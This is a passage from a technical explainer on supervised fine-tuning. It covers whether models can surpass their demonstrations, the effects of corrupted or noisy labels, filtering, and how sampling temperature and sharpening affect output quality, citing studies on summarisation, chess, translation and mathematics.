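The study also contains a supervised model that beat its demonstrations. On news articles, labellers gave these average scores out of 7:

| Source of the summary | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained 6.7-billion-parameter model, shown example summaries | 4.60 |
| Model of the same size after SFT on news summaries | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference summaries | 5.54 |
| T5, another model after SFT on news summaries | 5.92 |
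| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 |

The first three rows show the same pattern as the Reddit results and include the pretrained baseline those results lacked. SFT outputs were much better than the pretrained model's and slightly worse than the demonstrations. T5's outputs were better than the demonstrations, but the last row shows that the demonstrations set a low standard.

The references were highlights from news websites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The team examined 20 comparisons in which labellers strongly preferred the article's opening sentences over the reference. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10. T5 copied extensively from the articles, which makes it less likely to add information they don't contain. It also used beam search, which tracks several partial answers at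 once to find a probable complete one, so plain sampling might have given a lower score.

### The same comparison with radiologists

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, studied the "impression" in a radiologist's report, a short statement of what a scan's findings mean. For 200 scans from a cancer centre, they compared the original radiologist's impression with one from a commercial model fine-tuned on the centre's data and one from a general-purpose model. Ten clinicians judged the impressions without knowing the source of each.

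Three radiologists who had not written any of the reports favoured the fine-tuned model's impressions over the originals by 1.3 percentage points, and three oncologists favoured them by 5.4. The four radiologists who had written the reports favoured their own impressions by 9 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The radiologists who had written the reports did rate their own impressions as slightly more complete, at 2.87 out of 3 against 2.74 for the model's.

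Near parity like this would result if the model fit the demonstrations well, but also if the judges could not tell the outputs apart. The independent radiologists' agreement on which impression was best was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could still detect large differences, since they preferred both the original impressions and the fine-tuned model's to the general-purpose model's by about 30 points. Some of the study's authors work for a company that makes radiology software, and the commercial model's training may have included more than SFT. The result is therefore weaker evidence about SFT than the Reddit study, though the two agree.

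### How far a few good demonstrations go

LIMA's success with 1,000 demonstrations suggested that a model needs only a small number of good ones. Fiction is a demanding test because some of the best writers alive can write the demonstrations.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading creative-writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. They gave three chatbots the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on that author's books. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the copy to write each excerpt from its description.

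The writers then judged each other's work and the models' without knowing the source. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the experiment, reports that the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of comparisons with the prompted chatbots, but preferred the AI passage in 62 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuned models.

The gain over the model before fine-tuning is large, although the two figures cover different sets of authors and models. After fine-tuning, readers preferred the AI's writing more often for 24 of the 30 authors. The amount of text available for each author made almost no difference, as LIMA's supporters would expect.

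Some of the improvement may have come from removing flaws in GPT-4o's writing, since it had already been trained as a chatbot and was not just a pretrained model. A detector identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés partly explained why experts disliked the passages the detector flagged, and that this effect disappeared after fine-tuning.

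The results also depended on who judged the writing. College-educated general readers preferred the prompted chatbots' writing to the human writers' even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning increased that preference.

The experiment does not show whether the models matched their demonstrations, because they were compared with other writers imitating the same authors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they left out the original texts because judges might have recognised them or found them online. A model that beats a talented student at imitating Kazuo Ishiguro may still write much worse than Ishiguro.

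Small sets of demonstrations can also do harm. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on different amounts of the Reddit data and measured how often an AI judge preferred its summaries to the test-set summaries that people had picked as better.

| Training examples | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | 0.33 |
| 230 | 0.20 |
| 769 | 0.28 |
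| 3,000 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 |
| 12,000 | 0.53 |

The model needed about 6,000 examples to recover its initial win rate. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small set damages an ability the model already has, and that improving on that ability takes more data. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, began with win rates near zero and showed no dip.

Either SFT or direct preference optimisation could have caused the drop, because the team trained each model with both, one after the other, on the same data. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In the "human" data, people had chosen the better summary in each pair, but earlier models had written many of the candidates.

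The team also tried synthetic data, in which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries and a larger model picked the better one in each pair. This data cost about 2 cents an example, against an estimated $1.30 for human data. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 0.72 with it, compared with 0.59 for the best result with 10,000 human-labelled examples. An AI judge may be biased towards AI prose, though on 50 summaries the judge agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

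LIMA's result therefore does not extend to every small dataset. LIMA used carefully chosen demonstrations, while the Reddit summaries were ordinary and the Qwen model could already produce outputs nearly as good as the demonstrations.

### Demonstrations with errors put in on purpose

Studies that compare existing datasets cannot separate the effects of quality from those of style, length and topic. A cleaner method is to take correct demonstrations and introduce errors into a known share of them.

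Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, varied the quality of worked solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They first collected mistakes that a small model had made and sorted them into six kinds, such as multiplying instead of dividing. A program then inserted one kind of mistake into the first or last step of a solution and carried its consequences through the rest of the calculation. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 361 versions of the data, with mistakes inserted in between 0 and 100 per cent of the solutions.

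The model solved 43.61 per cent of the test problems within two attempts when trained on clean solutions. The average success rate fell steadily as the damage increased, to 13.80 per cent when every solution was damaged.

Accuracy fell steadily, but not in proportion to the share of clean solutions, because on average it stayed above zero even when none were left. This was probably because the solutions were damaged in different ways. In some versions both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, while in others the program restored the correct answer after wrong reasoning, or put a wrong answer after correct reasoning. In the worst version, accuracy fell to 0.04 per cent.

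The pretrained model's accuracy of 21.99 per cent is for a single attempt. Its accuracy with two attempts would be at least that and at most $1 - (1 - 0.2199)^2$, or 39 per cent, which it would reach if every problem were equally hard for it. SFT on clean solutions therefore improved on the pretrained model, and SFT on fully damaged ones made it worse on average.

After reinforcement learning, the average returned to about 60 per cent at every level of damage. Misra and colleagues then replaced the solutions with eight three-line examples, each containing a single wrong sum. Reinforcement learning after SFT on these examples reached 69.30 per cent, compared with 60.71 per cent after SFT on clean solutions and 35.00 per cent without SFT. They conclude that SFT mainly taught the model how to lay out an answer, and that the reasoning came from reinforcement learning. This fits the Superficial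 Alignment Hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one small model and one set of easy problems.

A more capable starting model can lose more from fine-tuning on incorrect demonstrations. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), a paper on GPT-4o, reports that accuracy and safety both fell dramatically when only a tenth of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. It puts the tolerable share of errors somewhere below 10 to 25 per cent, beyond which performance can deteriorate tenfold or more, and concludes that less fine-tuning is usually safer.

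A good fit to the data would produce part of this fall, because GPT-4o was nearly perfect on the tests before fine-tuning. If a model errs on 1 per cent of questions and then learns to match data that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, its errors increase tenfold, yet it is no worse than its data. This does not explain the loss of safety, because fitting wrong answers perfectly on one topic does not determine how a model behaves on others.

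*Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) reports that the damage to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, was less than proportional and largely reversible.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 examples, 60% of them corrupted | 39.1 |
| The same model with under 1.4% of its parameters disabled | 57.1 |
| 40,000 clean examples | 59.3 |

When only two fifths of its training data was clean, the model kept about two thirds of the score it could reach when trained on clean data alone. The corrupted set contained as many clean examples as the smaller, clean-only set, so the added bad examples lowered the score. Disabling the parameters linked only to the corrupted examples recovered most of the loss. The model had evidently learned to give good answers but assigned them too little probability. This resembles Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's two-mode analysis, in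 which training moves weight between behaviours that the model retains.

### Annotators of unequal skill

The harm done by a given share of errors can range from almost none to severe, depending on the task. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of three annotators labelling multiple-choice questions, with one label per question. The most skilled annotator in each group was right 90 per cent of the time and the least skilled 10 per cent. The third was right 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, so about 37, 50 or 63 per cent of all labels were correct. Wrong labels were chosen at random from the incorrect options.

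The accuracy of Flan-T5 Large, a model with 780 million parameters, after ordinary SFT on these labels was as follows.

| Correct labels in the data | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with two options |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 61.4% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 65.7% | 52.0% |
| 63% | 68.8% | 75.1% |
| 100% | 71.6% | 77.8% |

The distribution of the errors explains why neither column is proportional to the first. With four options and 37 per cent of labels correct, each wrong option gets about 21 per cent of the labels. The correct option is still the most common, so a model that answers with the most probable option can be right much more often than its training labels are. With two options, all 63 per cent of the wrong labels fall on the same option, and the model learns to choose it. Its accuracy of 26.3 per cent is close to the 22.2 per cent that the model trained on clean data would score with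 all its answers reversed.

In the four-option task, the model was clearly more accurate than its demonstrations overall. It was no more accurate than the best annotator, who was right 90 per cent of the time, but neither was the model trained on perfect labels, so the experiment is a poor test of whether a model can surpass its best annotator. The gain may not carry over to free text, where probability can be divided among several good answers, leaving each less likely than a stock reply.

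Ghiasvand and colleagues also propose a way to use the annotators' identities. Their method, REALM, learns a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 for each annotator $i$ along with the model. For a question with $K$ options, it assumes that annotator $i$ gives label $y$ with probability

$$\beta_i\,\pi(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}.$$

If $\beta_i$ is near zero, the method treats the annotator's labels as random guesses, and they barely affect the model. On the worst set of labels, REALM raised accuracy from 61.4 to 69.7 per cent with four options and from 26.3 to 76.5 per cent with two.

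The two-option result is surprising because the likelihood is higher for a model that is always wrong than for one that is always right. If the model is always right, the best reliabilities are 0.8 for the skilled annotator and 0 for the others, and the average loss is 0.57. If it is always wrong, the two unskilled annotators look 90 per cent accurate, and the loss falls to 0.45. REALM presumably avoided the always-wrong model because the pretrained model was already right more often than not and training lasted only 200 steps. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that with two options, reliability is hard to identify and the method needs a faster learning rate for $\beta_i$.

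REALM also helped with real annotators. One task was to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, using labels from a deliberate mix of the best and worst crowd workers. With one label per comment, REALM raised the accuracy of a smaller Flan-T5 from 84.7 to 92.4 per cent. It made no real difference on a dataset whose annotators were about equally skilled.

### What filtering can achieve

When someone can tell good demonstrations from bad ones, even imperfectly, the simplest remedy is to discard the ones that look bad. Suppose a fraction $g$ of the demonstrations are good, and a filter keeps good ones at rate $t$ and bad ones at rate $f$. Of the original set, a fraction $gt$ is good and survives, and a fraction $(1-g)f$ is bad and survives. A model that fits the filtered data perfectly therefore gives good answers with probability

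$$\frac{gt}{gt + (1-g)f}.$$

In the worked example, $g$ is 0.6. If the filter keeps 90 per cent of good demonstrations and 20 per cent of bad ones, the share of good answers rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.62, or 0.87. This is higher than the 0.8 share of the more skilled of the two writers. The extra information about quality comes from the filter, since the loss has not changed.

Filtering multiplies the odds of a good answer by $t/f$, which here raises them from 1.5 to 6.75. Strict filtering is usually better, because reducing $f$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of good answers to 0.93, while keeping every good demonstration raises it only to 0.88. However, strict filtering leaves a smaller dataset.

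The filter can be a human grader, a unit test or the model's own likelihood. The same formula applies to weighting demonstrations in the loss instead of discarding some of them. In that case, $t$ and $f$ are the average weights of good and bad demonstrations.

The formula applies separately to each prompt, which matters in practice. In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) built a 7-billion-parameter model for the mathematics section of India's engineering entrance examination. They used a model merged from three existing ones to write four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions, then kept the solutions whose final answer was correct, a method called rejection sampling.

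| Correct solutions out of four | Questions | Solutions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 0 |
| 1 | 9,647 | 9,647 |
| 2 | 9,066 | 18,132 |
| 3 | 12,643 | 37,929 |
| 4 | 67,247 | 268,988 |

About 64 per cent of the solutions passed the filter, which raised the share with correct final answers from 64 per cent to nearly 100. But it left no demonstrations for 24 per cent of the questions, where $g$ was zero or too small for four attempts to produce a correct solution. It also skewed the data towards easy questions, which accounted for 80 per cent of the remaining solutions. To correct for this, the team trained on only a tenth of the solutions to questions the model had answered correctly all four times, and saved the questions with no correct solution for reinforcement learning.

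The finished model scored 86.0 and 90.2 per cent on the two sessions of the 2025 examination. How much the filter contributed is unknown, because those scores also reflect reinforcement learning and Rastogi and colleagues did not train a version on unfiltered solutions. The LLaVA experiment is better evidence that filtering works, because training on its smaller clean set, which has the composition a perfect filter would have produced, gave a score 20 points higher than training on the full set. Checking only the final answer also lets through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so $f$ is above zero if quality includes the reasoning.

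### Good demonstrations that the model cannot live up to

A model can perform much worse than its demonstrations even when filtering has removed all their errors. Misra and colleagues' clean solutions were all correct, but the model trained on them solved fewer than half of the test problems in two attempts, so it had not acquired the ability that produced the solutions.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman et al. (2024) fine-tuned a model on answers to factual questions and varied the share of answers that it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its tendency to state falsehoods rose linearly, even though every demonstrated answer was correct. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm.

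One possible explanation is that the demonstrator knew the answer, but the model could reproduce it only by stating something it had no basis for, and may have learned to do the same on other questions. If so, the same demonstration can be good for one model and bad for another, and filtering based on the demonstration alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

The problem applies to ways of working as well as to facts. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out office tasks such as auditing payrolls and managing websites. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. An automated search first improved the harness for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, which raised the model's success rate over seven kinds of task from 29.2 to 78.0 per cent. Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro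 succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time with the same harness, which made it a natural teacher.

They fine-tuned the Qwen model on Gemini's successful runs, mixed with some of Qwen's own. Qwen's success rate fell to 63.1 per cent, with losses on all seven kinds of task. It did worse than Gemini and worse than the demonstrations, all of which had succeeded. A second small model, Gemma 4, also got worse when they repeated the procedure on one of the tasks.

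After fine-tuning on its teacher's demonstrations, the model used the harness's step-by-step recipe for calculations in 76.1 per cent of its runs, up from 30.8 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that it acquired the teacher's knowledge along with a style of planning that it could not carry out. In one payroll audit, for example, it worked out the correct answer but kept rechecking it and never submitted it.

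Their figures for the causes of failure only partly support this. They report each cause as a share of failures, but the number of failures also rose. If the failures they classified are typical of all failures, the shares convert to the following rates.

| | Before imitation | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| All failures, as a share of runs | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Planning, as a share of failures | 1.1% | 14.6% |
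| Planning, as a share of runs | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Lack of knowledge, as a share of failures | 46.2% | 44.5% |
| Lack of knowledge, as a share of runs | 10.2% | 16.4% |

Planning failures rose from almost none to more than one run in twenty, which accounts for about a third of the decline. Failures from lack of knowledge rose by slightly more, though their share of all failures fell. The new planning style therefore explains only part of the decline. The main evidence for the claim that imitation transferred the expert's knowledge is the greater use of the recipe.

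The effect also depended on the harness. With the original harness, the same procedure raised the Qwen model's success rate from 29.2 to 35.5 per cent, although planning failures became more common there too. Yu and colleagues argue that the improved harness suited the model's own way of planning, so a change of style hurt its performance more. The difference may also arise partly because a success rate of 78 per cent can fall further than one of 29 per cent.

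They got a better result when the demonstrations started from the Qwen model's own attempt at each task. They found the step at which the attempt went wrong and had the expert rewrite only that step, rather than change the model's whole way of working. SFT on these corrections gave a success rate of 79.7 per cent, a gain of 1.7 points. That gain is small given the variation between runs, but this training avoided the earlier 15-point loss. As in the interactive training that Viano and colleagues studied, the expert responded to the weaker model's own attempts.

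## Experiments on whether a model's most probable outputs are its best

A model that fits its data perfectly gives good answers as often as the demonstrations do, but only when its answers are sampled at temperature 1. After training, a developer can lower the temperature or decode greedily, so that users mostly see the model's more probable answers. If those are better than the model's average answer, users will see better answers, on average, than the demonstrations. In the previous section's experiments, greedy decoding did not make the Reddit summaries better than the ones people had written, but the model trained on four-option questions was right far more often than its training labels were.

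### One good wording or several

In the worked example, a temperature of 0.5 could raise or lower the share of good answers, depending on how many wordings their total probability of 0.6 was split among. The table shows the effect for other temperatures and numbers of wordings. The mediocre answer (probability 0.3) and the bad one (0.1) have one wording each.

| Wordings of the good answer | Share at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.25 | Near 0 |
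|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0 |

The good wordings are all equally good, and only their number changes in each row. Temperature acts on the probability of each individual output, not on their combined probability. Once three good wordings share the 0.6 probability, each is less likely than the stock mediocre reply, so lowering the temperature favours the mediocre reply.

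A general rule covers all these cases. Raise the probability of every complete answer to the power $\alpha = 1/T$ and rescale. Doing this with $\alpha$ above 1 is one form of sharpening, which means shifting probability towards the answers a model already rates most highly. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, show that the expected score then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha\big(r,\ \log \pi\big),$$

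where the average and the covariance are over the sharpened distribution. If answers are either right or wrong and $P_\alpha$ is the probability of a right one, the covariance equals

$$P_\alpha(1-P_\alpha)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log \pi \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log \pi \mid \text{wrong}]\big).$$

Sharpening helps on a prompt exactly when right answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the gap between these averages to identify when sharpening helps and when it hurts. If only the good answer counts as right, the gap at temperature 1 is 0.97 when that answer has one wording, 0.27 with two, −0.13 with three and −0.82 with six.

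The rule applies to complete answers, but ordinary temperature is applied to each token, and the two can move probability in opposite directions. In the earlier example, two answers began with token A and had probability 0.3 each, while the mode began with B and had probability 0.4. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers at $T = 0.5$ raises the mode's probability to 0.47. Applying the same temperature to each token lowers it to 0.31, because A has a total probability of 0.6 at the first step and sharpening increases it.

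One remedy for split wordings is to add up their probabilities before sharpening. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) does this for questions with a short final answer, summing each answer's probability over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. With six wordings, this restores the good answer's probability to 0.6, and a temperature of 0.5 again gives 0.78. As the sharpening grows stronger, the method approaches self-consistency, a popular technique that samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Deciding which outputs count as the same answer is much harder for essays.

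Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, plotted 100 answers to one question by meaning and found that the correct ones fell into several separate clusters. They also compared ways of keeping 25 answers out of 100 per problem. Choosing from different clusters kept at least one correct answer for up to 95 per cent of problems, compared with 92 per cent for keeping the 25 most probable.

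### Low temperature as a majority vote

The averaging result rules out beating the best demonstrator with plain samples when chance assigns the prompts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature can remove this limit. Their Proposition 2 says that a perfectly fitted model beats every demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if its most probable answers do. (Their formula applies the temperature to probabilities instead of log-probabilities, so its intermediate values differ from the ordinary ones, but both versions end at the most probable answer.)

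If each demonstrator always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the model's probability for an answer is the share of demonstrators who would give it. The most probable answer is then the one with the most votes, which is why they call this majority voting.

Lowering the sampling temperature can help even when all the demonstrations come from a single demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator faces ten options, answers correctly half the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. The correct option gets 55 per cent of the answers and each wrong option gets 5 per cent. A model fitted to these answers is right 55 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 93 per cent at 0.5 and always under greedy decoding. Proposition 3 generalises this to any demonstrator who is optimal apart from uniformly random lapses.

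Proposition 4 concerns specialists. In its example, three demonstrators are each perfect on a different third of the prompts and guess among ten options on the rest, so each averages 40 per cent. In their pooled answers to any prompt, the correct option has a probability of 0.4 and each wrong one has 0.067, so greedy decoding is always right. Unlike the lawyer and the cryptographer in the earlier example, these specialists do not answer more often in their own fields, so all of the gain comes from the decoding.

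Both results depend on errors being scattered, a condition Abreu and colleagues state as uncorrelated errors. If two of three demonstrators hold the same mistaken belief, the wrong answer has a probability of two thirds. Plain sampling is still right a third of the time, but greedy decoding never is. The errors were also concentrated in the two-option questions in the previous section, where all the wrong labels fell on the same option. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can outperform its demonstrators without voting, by learning to combine facts known to different experts. They argue that this requires varied phrasing in the data and examples of facts being combined.

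When prompts are assigned at random, an imitator's average sample can at best match its demonstrators, but its most probable answer can outperform them. Choosing that answer works like a vote among the demonstrators, so it can remove errors but can only produce an answer that some demonstrator gives. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

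### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. The full collection held about a billion games from 2023, but they trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They never gave the models the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. To rate each model, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

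At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its data at any temperature.

For the first model, the team also used Stockfish to judge individual moves in games against the program's lowest level.

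| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about two percentage points came largely from a minority of positions, some of which gained more than five points. This fits the voting explanation, since a weak player can play most positions adequately and still ruin the game with one blunder. Voting removes these blunders if different players make different ones.

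The team hypothesizes that the third model failed because stronger players' errors vary less. On this view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, players' choices did become less varied as the rating cap rose. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three datasets and mostly from openings, because later positions rarely recur. The results are also consistent with a rating ceiling near 1500 for networks of this size that are not given the board position, whatever their training data.

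The experiment also differs from the theorem, which assumes that every demonstrator could have answered every prompt. After about move 15, almost every position is unique, so the data contain at most one player's choice of move for it. The network must pool choices from similar positions, so the result depends on generalisation as well as on temperature.

Other tests by the team agree with the chess results. In a simulation with five noisy labellers, a model beat the best labeller when the labellers' errors were diverse and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved the answers of pretrained language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on a reading-comprehension test. Nobody knows how well the people whose writing trained those models would have done on the test, so this result shows only a gain over plain sampling.

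### Translation and the inadequacy of the mode

Votes for a chess move add up because the move has essentially one written form, while votes for a good translation of a sentence are split among many possible wordings. The translation systems of the 2010s learned by maximum likelihood from human translations, as in SFT, and usually decoded with beam search, which keeps a set number of partial translations (the beam size) at each step. A larger beam finds more probable translations, which researchers expected to be better.

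*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that widening the beam search, which usually finds more probable translations, improved quality only up to an optimal beam size. Quality was measured by BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. The optimum ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell beyond it mainly because wider beams returned shorter translations. Adjusting the model's scores for length moved the optimum to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still dropped with wider beams. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) found that a better rule for when to stop searching added 0.9 BLEU points to the length-adjusted method.

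Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised an exact search for a translation model's most probable output. For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set, the most probable output was an empty translation. Even a beam search with a beam of 100 usually missed the most probable output, and the system's translation quality depended on these search errors. They concluded that such models need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

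A model can closely match its demonstrators even if its most probable output is absurd. If each word of a 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.0008. An empty output with a probability of 0.001 is then more probable, although it would appear only about once in a thousand samples. The rest of the probability is spread thinly over a vast number of reasonable translations.

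Some of these modes came directly from bad demonstrations. Translation datasets contain a few supposed translations that copy the source sentence. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that beam search returned more of these copies as the beam widened, from 2.6 per cent of outputs at a beam size of 1 to 3.5 per cent at 20 on an English–French test. A copy can be the most probable output, despite being rare in the data, because there is only one way to write it. The first copied word is improbable, but the rest are almost certain once it appears. If the first word has a probability of 0.01 and the next 19 have 0.99 each, the copy has a probability of 0.008, ten times that of the 20-word translation above.

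*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) calls the general problem the inadequacy of the mode. The problem also affects open-ended writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports human ratings on a five-point scale, in which text from beam search scored 2.00, the lowest of the decoding methods, and human text scored 3.26.

### Probable text and good text

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 sentences that covered a wide range of probabilities under a language model. Ratings rose with probability over most of the range but fell for the most probable sentences, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap.

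A model's typical outputs can differ from its most probable one. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but real sequences have about 60. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that human-like text is typical in this sense, with a negative log-probability close to the model's entropy, which is the average for the model's own samples. Its data on human and machine text support this, as most high-quality text fell near that average. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) also found that a middle range of uncertainty was best in fiction. On one set of stories, quality peaked in the middle range for 79 per cent of the models used to measure the uncertainty of human text. Those quality scores came from a model trained on experts' preferences,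 so they are only a proxy for readers' opinions.

Shi and colleagues reached a practical version of the same conclusion by accepting only answers whose log-probability exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold to −2.5 rapidly improved how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Raising it further helped little, and above −1 it performed much worse because it rejected many correct answers. They recommend using probability to exclude very poor answers rather than maximising it.

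Probability can also track quality from one text to another and mislead a developer who is choosing a temperature. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the ideal case, that training turns an earlier model $p$ into

$$\pi_+(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

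where $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move from the old. Taking logarithms and averaging over a large set of samples gives

$$\overline{\log p} + \frac{\bar r}{\beta} \approx \text{constant},$$

because the average of $\log \pi_+$ settles near minus the model's entropy. A set of samples with a higher average probability under the earlier model must then have a lower average score.

Researchers took a model trained with reinforcement learning and generated 2,000 texts with each of 25 combinations of decoding method and temperature, then scored the texts with another model. Across individual texts, the score had a rank correlation of 0.38 with log-probability under the model from before reinforcement learning. Across large sets resampled from these texts, average score and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.93, and higher temperatures gave less probable text with higher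 scores. This reversal between individual texts and sets is an example of Simpson's paradox. Because of the reinforcement learning and the model-supplied scores, the evidence bears only indirectly on supervised fine-tuning.

### Probability as a guide to correct answers

Zenn and Geiping looked for a similar split in reasoning tasks. They tested 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, half only pretrained and half trained further. The six benchmarks covered competition mathematics, science, academic subjects, medicine, programming and instruction following. The eight decoding methods included low temperature, beam search, choosing the most probable of several samples, and two methods that approximate the sharpened distribution over whole answers.

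They asked four different questions about the link between probability and correctness, and the answers differed.

| Comparison | Does higher probability go with correctness? |
|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts in one benchmark | Usually, and very strongly in mathematics |
| Different answers to the same prompt | Not on average, except in mathematics |
| Different settings of one decoding method | No consistent link |
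| Different decoding methods | No consistent link |

The correlation in the first row mostly reflects confidence, because a model gives high probability to its answers on easy prompts, and those answers also tend to be right. The correlation grew with the model's accuracy and was negative for pretrained models on instruction following. Averaging answers within ten groups before computing the correlation made it look stronger than it is for individual answers, but a rank correlation without this grouping showed the same pattern.

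A decoder, however, has to choose among answers to one prompt. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on an easy prompt, where all its answers are probable, and 20 per cent of the time on a hard one, where all are improbable. Probability can separate these two prompts well without helping to choose an answer to either. The covariance rule depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

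Zenn and Geiping compared 32 answers to each prompt and found that the correlations between probability and correctness were spread symmetrically around zero across prompts. The correlations were more positive on prompts that the model usually got right, as expected if the voting account is correct. In self-consistency, weighting votes by probability mostly did worse than counting them equally. Changing a decoding method's settings almost always made its outputs more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.25, even when Zenn and Geiping chose each method's best setting in hindsight.

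That baseline limits what the experiment shows about temperature, because the 32 answers were sampled at 0.25, which had already removed most of the improbable ones. Probability may well separate good answers from bad at temperature 1 but stop doing so once the worst are gone, as happened in the pass-mark test. The experiment is therefore better evidence against sharpening further than against sharpening at all. The team also limited answers to 3,072 tokens and mostly turned off the models' long reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

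### Fine-tuning a model on its own likeliest answers

A model can be trained to favour its most probable answers, so that it doesn't have to search for them each time. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call one version of this SFT-Sharpening. For each prompt, they sample $N$ answers from the model at temperature 1 and keep the one to which the model assigns the highest log-probability. They then fine-tune the model on the kept answers with ordinary SFT. The demonstrations therefore come from the starting model itself, without any outside judgement of their quality.

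Their theory asks how many samples this takes. Let $y^*(x)$ be the starting model's most probable answer to $x$, and define

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

An answer with probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ draws to turn up, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the average number of draws needed to find the mode. This is coverage of the model's own mode, whereas the coverage profile described earlier concerned the demonstrator's answers. Suppose we want the trained model to give the mode a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. If the model class can represent the filtered answers, it is enough to take, up to constant factors,

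$$n \approx \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\delta\varepsilon} \ \text{ prompts and } \ N \approx \frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ answers to each.}$$

They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a total number of samples that grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$.

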